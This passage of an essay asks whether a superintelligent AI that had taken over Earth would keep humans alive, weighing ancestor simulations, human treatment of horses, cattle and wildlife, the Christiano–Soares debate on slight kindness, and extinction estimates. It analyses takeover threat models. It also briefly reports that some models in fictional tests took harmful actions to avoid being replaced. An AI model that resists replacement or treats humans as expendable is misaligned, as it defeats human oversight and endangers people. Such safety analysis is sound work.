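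There are good reasons to expect that most posthumans won't simulate their ancestors. But some people today build cathedrals out of matchsticks, though very few want to, and a varied civilization with a trillion members would probably include some who liked watching simulated ancestors. Brain stimulation wouldn't tempt those who cared about the ancestors and not just about feeling pleasure. Competition might still eliminate such hobbies if anyone who wasted resources fell behind, but it would have to be extraordinarily fierce because this hobby would take so little computing time.

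In *Objections*, the philosopher David Pearce considers the reply that posthuman motives may be beyond our understanding. He answers that, if they are, we can't assign a significant probability to posthumans choosing this particular activity from an immense range of others, and the probability might be vanishingly small.

A tiny probability of ancestor simulations could mean that very few civilizations run them, or that probably none ever does. If one civilization in ten million runs them, simulated people could still be the great majority, as in the last row of the table. But if there is only one chance in ten million that any civilization ever runs them, then almost certainly nobody lives in one, however many simulations an interested civilization could run. Pearce would need the probability to be of the second kind, and ignorance of posthuman motives doesn't establish that. It also leaves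 open whether different civilizations want very different things.

### Bans on simulated suffering

Pearce also objects on moral grounds. He argues that ancestor simulations seem plausible only because of how people describe them, and asks whether our descendants are likely to recreate Auschwitz, slavery, torture and witch-burning. He writes that today we would lock up a sociopath who announced a terrorist attack "in the guise of 'running an ancestor-simulation'".

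Bostrom considers a milder version of this objection, that creating a human race would be immoral. He finds this unclear, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. Pearce answers that unless the simulators have infinite computing power, every world like ours takes the place of a paradise they could have run. He adds that people care for children with genetic diseases but don't set out to create more of them.

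*Resurrection through simulation* (Jacob Cannell, 2012) points out that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do. It adds that a simulated person could also have a joyful afterlife, which might make the earlier suffering seem small. This makes a simulated life better than no life, but Pearce compares it with a paradise. Someone who chooses to simulate ancestors has to value them more than the happy strangers who could exist in their place. Cannell thinks people often do, especially when they have lost someone they love.

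Turchin would reduce the suffering by skipping the moments of unbearable pain and calculating only their effects. He admits this makes the copies less accurate. Suppose a man has a toothache all night and then decides whether to pay for an implant. If no record of his decision survives, the AI can simulate the whole night to find out what he would have chosen, or it can spare him the pain and pick his decision at random.

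Even if nearly everyone agreed with Pearce, a few people who didn't could still run a huge number of simulations. Bostrom notes that moral agreement would need a way to be enforced. With the numbers in the first row of the table, a ban that stopped 9,999 out of every 10,000 simulations would still leave about 9 percent of people living in a simulation. Enforcement would be difficult because one large computer could run many simulations quickly. A single AI in full control might be able to enforce a ban, and so might a civilization that inspected every large computer. Jenkins expects a future society to overcome the ethical and legal obstacles to historical simulation, in which case no ban would last.

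Pearce relies more on posthuman kindness than on police. He believes greater intelligence includes a greater capacity for empathy, so nobody who understood what it is like to burn as a witch would recreate the experience. However, an AI could, like a skilled torturer, understand pain perfectly and still not mind causing it. Pearce's view seems more plausible for descendants who inherited human sympathy and chose to strengthen it.

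He objects to creating new people who suffer, but this objection gives no reason to abandon people who already exist. An agent that accepted it might refuse to run any ancestor simulations and still look after everyone on Earth, though it would probably want to change them so that they no longer suffered.

### Characters without minds

An agent that enjoys watching people may not need them to be conscious. Pearce suggests that posthumans could simulate their ancestors' behavior as we simulate the weather, without creating any conscious experience. He sees no evidence that simulated people would have experiences.

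Bostrom says it isn't obvious whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If nothing can, anyone who makes perfectly realistic characters will make conscious ones, whether they mean to or not. But most entertainment doesn't need perfect realism. Hanson expects that simulators would save computing power by generating distant people from statistics or old recordings, and that some people in a crowd might only move a little and mumble, like film extras.

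A few enthusiasts might insist on real minds even if they couldn't tell the difference, and those few could still create a vast number of simulated people. But they would be unusual even among enthusiasts, because simulations without real minds would be just as entertaining. Someone who wants company has more reason to insist, and so does a widow who wants her husband back, since she would not be satisfied if she learned that he felt nothing.

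### What an amused agent would keep

Suppose a superintelligence controls Earth and enjoys people. Hanson advises anyone who may be living in an entertaining simulation to be funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic or heroic, to take part in pivotal events, and to keep the famous people around them interested. He means this as advice on how to stay in the simulation, but it also suggests that an agent who keeps people for amusement would drop those who don't entertain it. That could include most of the eight billion people now alive, who are neither famous nor near a pivotal event.

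An agent guided by taste has little reason to leave even interesting people as they are. Moravec says an AI might recall the past accurately or enhance it artistically, depending on its purposes. He thinks our own present is most likely a complete fabrication that never physically happened. An agent looking for a good story can choose among countless histories besides the true one. It can shorten the dull years, make the hero wittier, or invent characters that suit it better than any human would.

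Unlike an agent seeking amusement, a historian wants an accurate recreation of the past, because an improved version is useless as evidence. A grieving relative also wants a particular person, not a more amusing one. Cannell describes the value of recreating someone as highest for oneself, lower for family and then acquaintances, and lower still for people who are only vaguely similar. On this scale, recreating a specific ancestor is better than recreating someone roughly typical of the period, which is better than creating a person at random. A close copy is worth nearly as much as an exact one, so some errors are acceptable. Most living people would rank low on this scale for an agent that isn't related to them.

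| What the agent wants | What would satisfy it best | What it needs from people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | A cast that it selects, edits or invents | At most a few amusing individuals |
| Company | Companions who are quick and to its taste | Nothing, unless it is already fond of someone |
| Nostalgia | A past that feels right | Perhaps some memories of the period |
| Knowledge of history | An accurate record | Their memories, which scans would contain |
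| The return of its dead | Those people, or very close copies | Any evidence they have about the dead |
| Continued life for people it loves | Those people, alive | The people themselves |

Only the last of these wants gives the agent a reason for preservation that a scan or a substitute can't satisfy. Our descendants might easily feel this way about their living relatives, and so might the emulation of a person whose children were still alive. An AI would have such an attachment only if its training happened to produce it.

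Attachment to a few people could end up protecting many more. Turchin argues that a single resurrected person would be lonely and would want her parents back, who would want theirs, until everyone who had ever lived was alive again. Similarly, if an AI loved one living woman and wanted her to be content, it would have to keep the people she would miss, and then the people they would miss. With 150 people in each circle and no overlap between circles, five steps would include all eight billion people. Real circles overlap a great deal, so it would take more. But the AI would have to be unwilling to deceive her. Otherwise it could replace her friends with imitations she couldn't tell from the originals, and she might be the only human it kept.

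## What human treatment of weaker creatures shows

Humans decide whether most other large animals survive, so people on both sides of this debate cite how we have treated them. Musk finds our treatment of chimpanzees reassuring, while others point to horses or ants. The cases differ greatly because people keep different animals for different reasons.

### Horses after the tractor

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910. American census counts confirm the size of the fall but show a slightly later peak.

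| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million |
| 1910 | 24.1 million |
| 1920 | 25.2 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million |

These figures, from USDA's *Horses and Mules*, show a fall of 88 percent between 1920 and 1959. They include mules, whose numbers kept growing for longer. *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, gives a peak of 21.4 million for farm horses alone at the start of 1915.

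Farmers replaced horses with tractors because tractors were better, even though horses could still pull a plow. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study in the South in which tractors cut the operating expenses of some jobs by up to half. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. From 1948 to 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered a number of these animals for animal food equal to about 40 percent of the fall in their population. People fed most of the meat from these animals, which they no longer needed, to dogs and cats they were fond of.

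Much of the decline in horse numbers would have happened without slaughter, though. Few horses live past 30, so the population would have shrunk once owners stopped breeding replacements. An AI that had no use for people but was in no hurry could let humanity dwindle in the same way, without killing anyone.

The number of horses has since partly recovered. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts it at 6.65 million in 2023, although this includes horses that a farm census would miss. According to the council's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), people now use horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. Only 1.23 percent of Maryland households own one, so a small minority of enthusiasts can sustain a large population.

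These enthusiasts also changed which horses exist. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while mules became rare. How many horses enthusiasts breed also depends on what they can afford. Registrations across the main American breeds averaged 280,000 a year in the early 2000s but fell after the Great Recession, to about 105,000 in 2019.

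### Food, company and research

Cattle are far more numerous than horses because people still want what cattle produce. USDA's *Cattle* (2026) counts 86.2 million in the United States at the start of the year. Leatherbiz's *EU reports fall in cattle herd as global figures grow* cites a United Nations estimate of nearly 1.6 billion worldwide in 2024, up 8.7 percent since 2015. The Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that the world's cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than all humans combined. The FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) reports that they produced 797 million tonnes of milk in 2024.

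Humans breed cattle in huge numbers because they are useful, but this did not save their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in Poland in 1627. Nor does it give individual cattle long lives. A cow can live for 20 years, but farmers usually send beef cattle to slaughter before they are three. Usefulness may not protect cattle as a group forever, either. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites projections that growing meat from cells on a large scale could free up to 99 percent of the land that livestock now use. Farmers would then no longer need most cattle, just as they needed fewer plow horses once tractors began replacing them around 1920.

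Pets come closest to what Minsky hoped for. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* quotes figures of about 471 million pet dogs and 373 million pet cats in 2018. There are perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, so pet dogs, which people bred from wolves for their own convenience, are nearly 2,000 times more common.

Belonging to a popular species doesn't guarantee care. The same paper quotes an estimate that about three-quarters of the world's dogs roam freely, many of them without owners. American animal shelters still kill hundreds of thousands of dogs and cats a year because nobody takes them in. An AI that was fond of humans might similarly look after the ones it chose and neglect the rest.

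Scientists keep laboratory animals for information and usually kill them once they have it. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures, the lowest annual total under a law that dates from 1986. Nearly half consisted of breeding genetically altered animals. Inspectors and researchers classed about 1 percent of the experiments as severe. In 2023, laboratories in the EU and Norway used nearly eight million animals that had not been used before, according to EARA, an association that promotes animal research. *Over 3 million animals used in experiments*, by Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a German group that opposes such research, quotes official figures showing that in a single year laboratories killed 1.1 million animals they had bred but never needed.

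British law lets researchers experiment on cats, dogs, horses and primates only if they can show that no other species would do. Pigs and rats don't have this extra protection, so the law seems to reflect how fond people are of a species and how closely it resembles humans more than its ability to suffer.

Horses also do better than mice because laboratories reuse them, mostly to take blood. Horses went through 12,101 experimental procedures in Great Britain in 2025, but only 100 horses and related animals entered research for the first time. A curious AI might likewise keep the people who continued to supply something new.

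### Wild animals

Wild animals have mostly suffered because humans wanted their meat or their land, not because anyone wanted them gone. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 species of large mammal that died out as humans spread across the world, though a changing climate may have contributed. A hundred thousand years ago, land mammals, nearly all of them wild, weighed about 120 million tonnes in total, according to Our World in Data. Wild land mammals now weigh about 20 million tonnes.

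Counts of extinct species understate how far wild animals have declined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, while only about 2 percent of their species have died out. Over the same period, the total weight of wild mammals fell from 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The combined weight of humans and their domestic mammals grew to 1,100 million tonnes. If an AI treated people as we have treated whales, most people would die even though the human species would survive.

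Humans occasionally set out to destroy something completely, as they did with smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but one American and one Russian laboratory still hold frozen samples of the virus. If a virus counts as a creature, this is the closest human equivalent to killing a dangerous population and storing a record of it for study.

Musk is right that people have set aside reserves for chimpanzees, but every great ape species except ours is endangered or critically endangered. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. Hunters with guns increasingly threaten primates there. Mountain gorillas, however, have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand, because guards and vets look after them and tourists pay to see them.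 A permit to visit Rwanda's gorillas costs $1,500, so both amusement and affection support these animals.

People even care for some chimpanzees that are no longer used in research. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015 and now pays for many of the former research animals to live in sanctuaries. But there are only a few hundred of these chimpanzees, and nobody has made similar arrangements for laboratory mice.

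In 2011, the biologist Dalia Conde and colleagues found that zoos held about one in seven threatened species of land vertebrate. Przewalski's horse disappeared from the wild in the 1960s, and every one alive today descends from about a dozen captive animals. Conservationists have returned some of the horses to Mongolia. But a zoo that wants to save a species may not want every member of it. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the breeding program already had plenty of giraffes with similar genes.

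### What humanity gives up for wildlife

*Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15 percent of world output. An AI might give up a billionth of its resources by leaving Earth habitable, which is less than a millionth of that share.

This is only a rough measure of how much people care about animals, since some of the money protects water supplies, fisheries and tourism. Government subsidies that damage nature also undo some of the good, and the report estimated them at roughly two to four times the spending on protecting it.

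The money hasn't been enough either. *Financing Nature* estimated that proper protection would cost $722 billion to $967 billion a year, around 1 percent of world output. In the terms used earlier, human v for wildlife is about 0.15 percent and c is about 1 percent, which is why many species keep declining even though v is far above zero. An AI with the resources of many stars would face a much smaller c. If it were as generous to us as we are to wildlife, it could easily leave us the whole planet, but we can't infer from human budgets whether an AI would be generous at all.

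### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, replied that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks inside walls or chasing other insects off crops.

Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms a day, which would be about $3 worth of sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. The ants could therefore keep its floor clean for perhaps $5 a day, while a human cleaner in America charges around $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, but an AI could tell us both.

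Better communication often leads to ownership instead of trade. People can communicate with dogs and horses, and sometimes reward them with treats, but they also decide where the animals live, whether they breed and when they die. Even a shared language doesn't prevent ownership, since slaveholders could talk with the people they enslaved.

Besides language, ants lack the ability to remember a promise or plan around one, so an ant that agreed to stay out of the kitchen would probably be back within a week. Humans can keep agreements with each other, but an AI might find us too slow or unreliable for the deals it cared about. Even if ants could bargain, we might regard an offer to leave the house in return for honey as extortion, and poison them to discourage others.

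Grace accepts that ants can do things we can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can. People wish for tiny workers partly because they can't build a robot as small and cheap as an ant. Soares's reply, that an AI could turn our atoms into a better trading partner, applies to an AI that can build one.

The most modest version of her argument is the easiest to defend. A creature with no skills can still get out of the way if it understands a warning, which makes it easier to spare. A builder who could ask a colony of ants to move might well do so before pouring the concrete. People could likewise make themselves less of an obstacle to an AI, provided it left them somewhere to go.

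### Retired AI models

People have also started to preserve artificial agents. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with them and suitable software can run the model again.

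Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons for preserving old models and retiring them with care. In fictional test scenarios, some models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Most speculatively, the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also interviews each model before retiring it and records its wishes, without promising to act on them.

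A powerful agent's motives for preserving or simulating weaker agents resemble people's motives for keeping animals, except for the worry about resistance, which would matter little to a superintelligence in secure control.

Anthropic calls its promise to preserve model weights "a small and low-cost first step". A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fit on a single two-terabyte drive. Keeping a model available to the public takes far more resources because the company has to reserve computing power for it, and the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise for going beyond anything other AI labs had done, but wanted a practical way to keep using the old models.

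Anthropic later did more for one of these models, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still talk to it. When the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users love this model and that researchers find it especially interesting. The update doesn't promise the same for other models, although Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models public again.

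Every released model is stored, while a favorite is kept running. An AI that cared about people to a similar degree might scan everyone but run only a few of the scans. Unlike a copy of a model's weights, a brain scan might not be exact.

### How far the analogy holds

Humans evolved to care for their children and companions, and a puppy's face can set off the same feelings. An AI didn't evolve this way, though it might have learned something similar from human writing, or learned only to describe it. But human sympathy is also uneven, and people often treat dogs much better than pigs. An AI that cared about minds more consistently than we do could treat us better than we treat most animals, even if it found us much less appealing than we find dogs.

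The cases also involve humans, who can't yet build good substitutes for many animals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that far fewer real horses would be left if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. A superintelligence might prefer facsimiles of people for the same reasons. But good substitutes would also remove many of our reasons for hurting animals. People with cultured meat don't need to slaughter animals, and an AI with good simulations wouldn't need to experiment on living people. The originals might then flourish or disappear, depending on whether anyone wanted them for their own sake.

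Differences among humans have saved some animals and harmed others. Horses survive because one household in a hundred wants them, even if the other 99 don't care. Gorillas need armed guards because a few poachers can undo the work of the many people who protect them. A band of Stone Age hunters couldn't have saved the mammoth by sparing it, since another band could have killed the animals it left. A single AI in control of Earth could save us by its own decision, because it wouldn't have to stop others from killing us. But if it didn't want us, there might be no minority of enthusiasts to keep us alive.

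## Whether a slight concern for others would be enough

Christiano is hopeful because one weak preference among a single AI's many stronger ones could play the same role as the minority of enthusiasts that keeps horses alive. If the AI weakly prefers to let existing people live, and sparing them takes a billionth of its resources or less, that preference could save everyone while changing almost nothing else the AI does.

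### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued about this with Soares in 2023, in the comments under one of Soares's essays. By concern, Christiano meant caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and wanting them to get what they themselves want. Someone who only likes the look of cows doesn't have this concern, because that person might be happier with better-looking cows. Christiano called it "kindness" but thought the word a poor fit, and Soares proposed "pseudokindness". An agent's degree of pseudokindness is roughly the share of its resources that it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Christiano's argument requires only enough pseudokindness for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species.

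His argument has five premises:

1. Humans have this concern, and collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on it.
2. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so it would be strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less of it.
3. An AI's preferences will probably be messy and numerous, and the more there are, the likelier it is that at least a trillionth of them are pseudokind.
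4. Neither training nor competition does much to remove a preference that takes so little to satisfy.
5. Killing humans would gain an AI only about a trillionth to a billionth more resources.

He concludes that nobody should be confident an AI would kill everyone for such a small gain. He still thinks a takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, through conflict, rapid industrialization or AI preferences that rule out human survival.

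Whether the third premise holds depends on how the AI's preferences arise. Suppose an AI has 1,000 preferences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being pseudokind. If the chances are independent, the AI has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one pseudokind preference, and with 10,000 preferences it almost certainly has one. But if a single training process either instills pseudokindness or doesn't, the chance could stay at one in 1,000 however many preferences there are.

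Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favors, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, and used empathy to predict each other. Christiano answers that if many separate accidents each add a little kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have had some too. For instance, AIs learn by imitating people who are known to be kind, and developers reward them for behaving kindly.

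Any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it. This is a reply to the suspicion that humans treat kindness as important only because they happen to have it. Christiano thinks that suspicion would be a fair complaint about a prediction that AIs will love art.

Christiano found one objection more compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, and this continued training could eventually remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, which it might be if developers spent years rewarding AIs for winning at business or war.

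Competition after a takeover could have a similar effect. One participant in a later discussion worried that slight concern for others would wear away as AIs built other AIs over many generations. But if a pseudokind AI grew a billionth less than its rivals in each generation, it would be only a millionth smaller after 1,000 generations. The worry is more serious if the AIs are racing, since an AI then loses far more by sparing humans.

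### Caring in the wrong way

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. He doubts that it would do so in that way. An AI might grant every wish, and then only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He suspects that people need help with what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and he considers this a very specific thing for an AI to care about.

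He also denies that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. If $5 could satisfy the preferences of every fish, he might spend it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An agent can therefore leave a small preference unsatisfied, even when satisfying it takes few resources, because it would rather use them for something slightly different.

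Christiano thinks this misdescribes how ordinary people help, because most people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help hate what they are doing. He imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive and wondering whether the humans will murder them or transform their society into something just as bad. He thinks humans with nothing to gain from killing them would more likely let them get on with their lives. Other participants similarly argued that an agent afraid of getting someone's preferences wrong can choose not to interfere.

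In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has all of our values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first would eventually attend to us, but the second might not, however strongly it held the values it had. For example, an AI with every human value except a love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever.

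Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways an AI might care a little about people and still treat them badly. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might upload everyone and leave them alone, and the first upload to master the simulated world could become its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes. They expect that an AI's other preferences would distort its weak preference about people, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to edit them.

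Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 discussion, expects the concern to change as an AI thinks about it. He suspects that on reflection he would not favor beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. He compares this to how people stopped caring about pleasing the gods of the sky because they came to think the idea of such gods was confused, not because they became harsher. An AI might likewise decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused idea. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, after reflection, want to end the lives of people who wished to go on living.

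Christiano seems right that an AI trying to give people what they want would notice that they don't want to die. Soares's objection is stronger against an AI with some other human-related preference, such as a liking for human conversation or approval. This AI isn't trying to give people what they want, so it would have every reason to build facsimiles. The number of vaguely kind preferences an AI might have therefore matters less than how many of them are directed at existing people and what those people want. Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange, coming to think there was at least a one in 1,000 chance that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

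### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Even an AI that cares slightly about the right people might do nothing for them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and they take up the same space in your pantry, you buy only peaches rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, if preserving Earth meant losing one galaxy in a billion, the AI would be giving up a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, for one planet.

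Suppose an AI has R units of resources and gets a value of 5 from each unit it spends on its main project and 0.05 from each unit it spends on people. If it spends x on people, the total value is

5(R − x) + 0.05x.

Each unit spent on people lowers the total by 4.95, so the AI spends nothing on them, however large R is.

The result changes if each further unit spent on a goal is worth less than the one before. With logarithms, a common way to represent this, the total is

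5 ln(R − x) + 0.05 ln x,

which is largest when x is R/101, or about 1 percent of R. If the AI's concern for people were a billion times weaker than its main desire, it would spend about a billionth of its resources on them. Here slight concern does lead to a slight share.

Even if the AI's values don't have diminishing returns, people can also survive if it places a fixed value on keeping existing people alive. In an example from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, the AI loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills. It gains 10 units from whatever humans do with a star, and 1,000 from using the star for its own purposes. It would lose eight billion units by killing all eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people a star of their own, because it would gain 10 units and lose 1,000.

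This AI would gladly leave Earth its sunlight, but it would not wait long for humanity's sake. If a month's delay puts a few billion stars out of reach, a delay of only an hour or two loses eight million. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each person several hundred times more than in the example.

| How the AI values people | What it does |
|---|---|
| Each unit of resources spent on people has a small, constant value | Spends everything on its main project |
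| Each further unit spent on any goal is worth less | Gives people a share roughly in proportion to its concern |
| The survival of existing people has a fixed value | Spares them if this is worth more than what it gives up, and does nothing further for them |
| Each human-like being has a constant value, and making them is its best use of resources | Fills the universe with facsimiles |

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to use a billionth of your resources on something even after learning how rich you are. He agreed that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone, since to such an AI humans happened to be using the matter first. But he thinks people often care in other ways, and that even most people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader who raised the objection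 agreed that this describes some common behavior of humans, and of minds that work like a parliament of bargaining parts, but thought it a bad description of AIs that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward.

This reader also warned that an AI's quick answers may exaggerate its concern. Suppose a model chooses to help people 1 percent of the time when asked once. If helping takes three steps and the model decides afresh at each one, it will complete all three only once in a million attempts.

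If small preferences matter, harmful ones matter too. An AI might have a slight wish to restore Earth's ecosystems or make the planet beautiful, and either could be bad for the people living there. Greenblatt answers that an AI could do something else with Earth and still keep its inhabitants alive elsewhere using very few resources. This answer works only if the AI also has a slight wish to keep them alive.

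### How current AIs treat weaker creatures

Today's AIs learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may not be 95 percent nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way.

Developers train AIs to treat humans well, so how AIs treat animals may be better evidence of how they treat the weak when nobody has asked them to be kind. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had used with people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more prejudice against animals, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human over as many as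 100 dogs or pigs. They favored humans more strongly than human adults or children did.

The models' answers about chimpanzees are more worrying for humans. When a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental ability both needed the only dose of a medicine, all seven models showed no preference, whereas people favored the human. When the chimpanzee was the more able of the two, five of the seven favored the chimpanzee. A superintelligence that ranked lives this way would put itself and many minds it could build above us. Jotautaitė and colleagues caution that mentioning mental ability may have led the models to give it weight, and that the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data.

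*Utility Engineering* (2025) also gives some reason for worry. It reports exchange rates inferred from models' choices between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. The researchers fitted logarithmic curves to the choices, so each additional life counted for less than the one before. An AI that valued galaxies in the same way would give a small share of them to something it cared about slightly, but a curve fitted to lives is weak evidence about galaxies.

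Larger models make moral choices more like ours. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations, the largest with several thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. A tenfold increase in size brought a model's choices in moral dilemmas about 21 percent closer to people's. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve its distance from people's choices. Becoming more like humans would also be of limited help to us, given how humans treat animals.

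*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten AI models act by having them book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. The best model avoided animal exploitation 64.7 percent of the time and the worst 19 percent, while choosing at random would have avoided it 65 percent of the time. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so the low scores partly reflect obedience to the customer, though a model with a strong concern for animals would still have looked for something else.

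*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested whether models would use a little extra fuel to spare animals. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal was in the way, a model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually for two units of fuel out of about 200. In one version, the models were told that the score would depend partly on the driver's morality, which was left undefined. In that version, the share of animals killed ranged from 0.4 to 98.8 percent across models. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

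When the researchers removed the line about morality, all six of the reasoning models they compared killed at least 84 percent of the animals. Three killed every one, even though going around takes no extra fuel in about a fifth of encounters, so their v for animals was zero. With the line included, v was far above zero for most of the reasoning models. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 percent of the animals when going around took eight units of fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the fuel required, killing 17 percent at one unit and nearly 39 percent at eight.

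Small changes in wording also mattered. Adding four points about how the tractor works raised the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash killed from about 4 percent to 39 percent. Some models wrote that they were playing a game, so they might take more care with real animals. But Gemini killed many animals while reasoning that it should treat simulated livestock with respect. DeepSeek V3.1 spared nearly all of the animals, even though it sometimes wrote that killing them in a game was fine.

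These results support Christiano's premise that training on human writing can produce a willingness to give something up for the weak. They also suggest that whether an AI acts on that willingness depends heavily on its instructions. An AI that had taken over would no longer have to follow anyone's instructions, so its treatment of people would depend on which of these behaviors it kept.

### Maternal instincts

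Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants developers to try to give AIs a much stronger concern for people, something like maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep AIs submissive once the AIs are much more intelligent than they are. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into an AI. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with his framing and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

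An AI attached to people as a mother is to her child would avoid two of the problems with slight concern. A mother would not accept a copy of her child or a more charming replacement. She will also make large sacrifices for her child, so a month's delay or a risky moment in a takeover wouldn't outweigh a similar concern in an AI. But evolution gave mothers this attachment over millions of years, and it usually covers only their own young. An AI might become attached to its developers, or to the first users it talked with, and care no more about everyone else than most parents care about children on another continent.

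### Estimates of the odds

Greenblatt's estimates, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He gives an 85 percent chance that these AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that a small motivation isn't enough at about 20 percent, because the AIs might be impatient, be racing each other or never get around to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that the AIs have a small motivation and that it is enough.

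He also gives a 30 percent chance that the AIs have a large motivation to keep humans alive, meaning they would use more than a thousandth of their resources to do it. That lowers the 20 percent estimate to about 15 percent. Some AIs also might not want rapid industrial growth. His final estimate is about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

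He adds to this a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. If growth doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself does. The total chance of extinction is about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. So he expects about half of all people to die.

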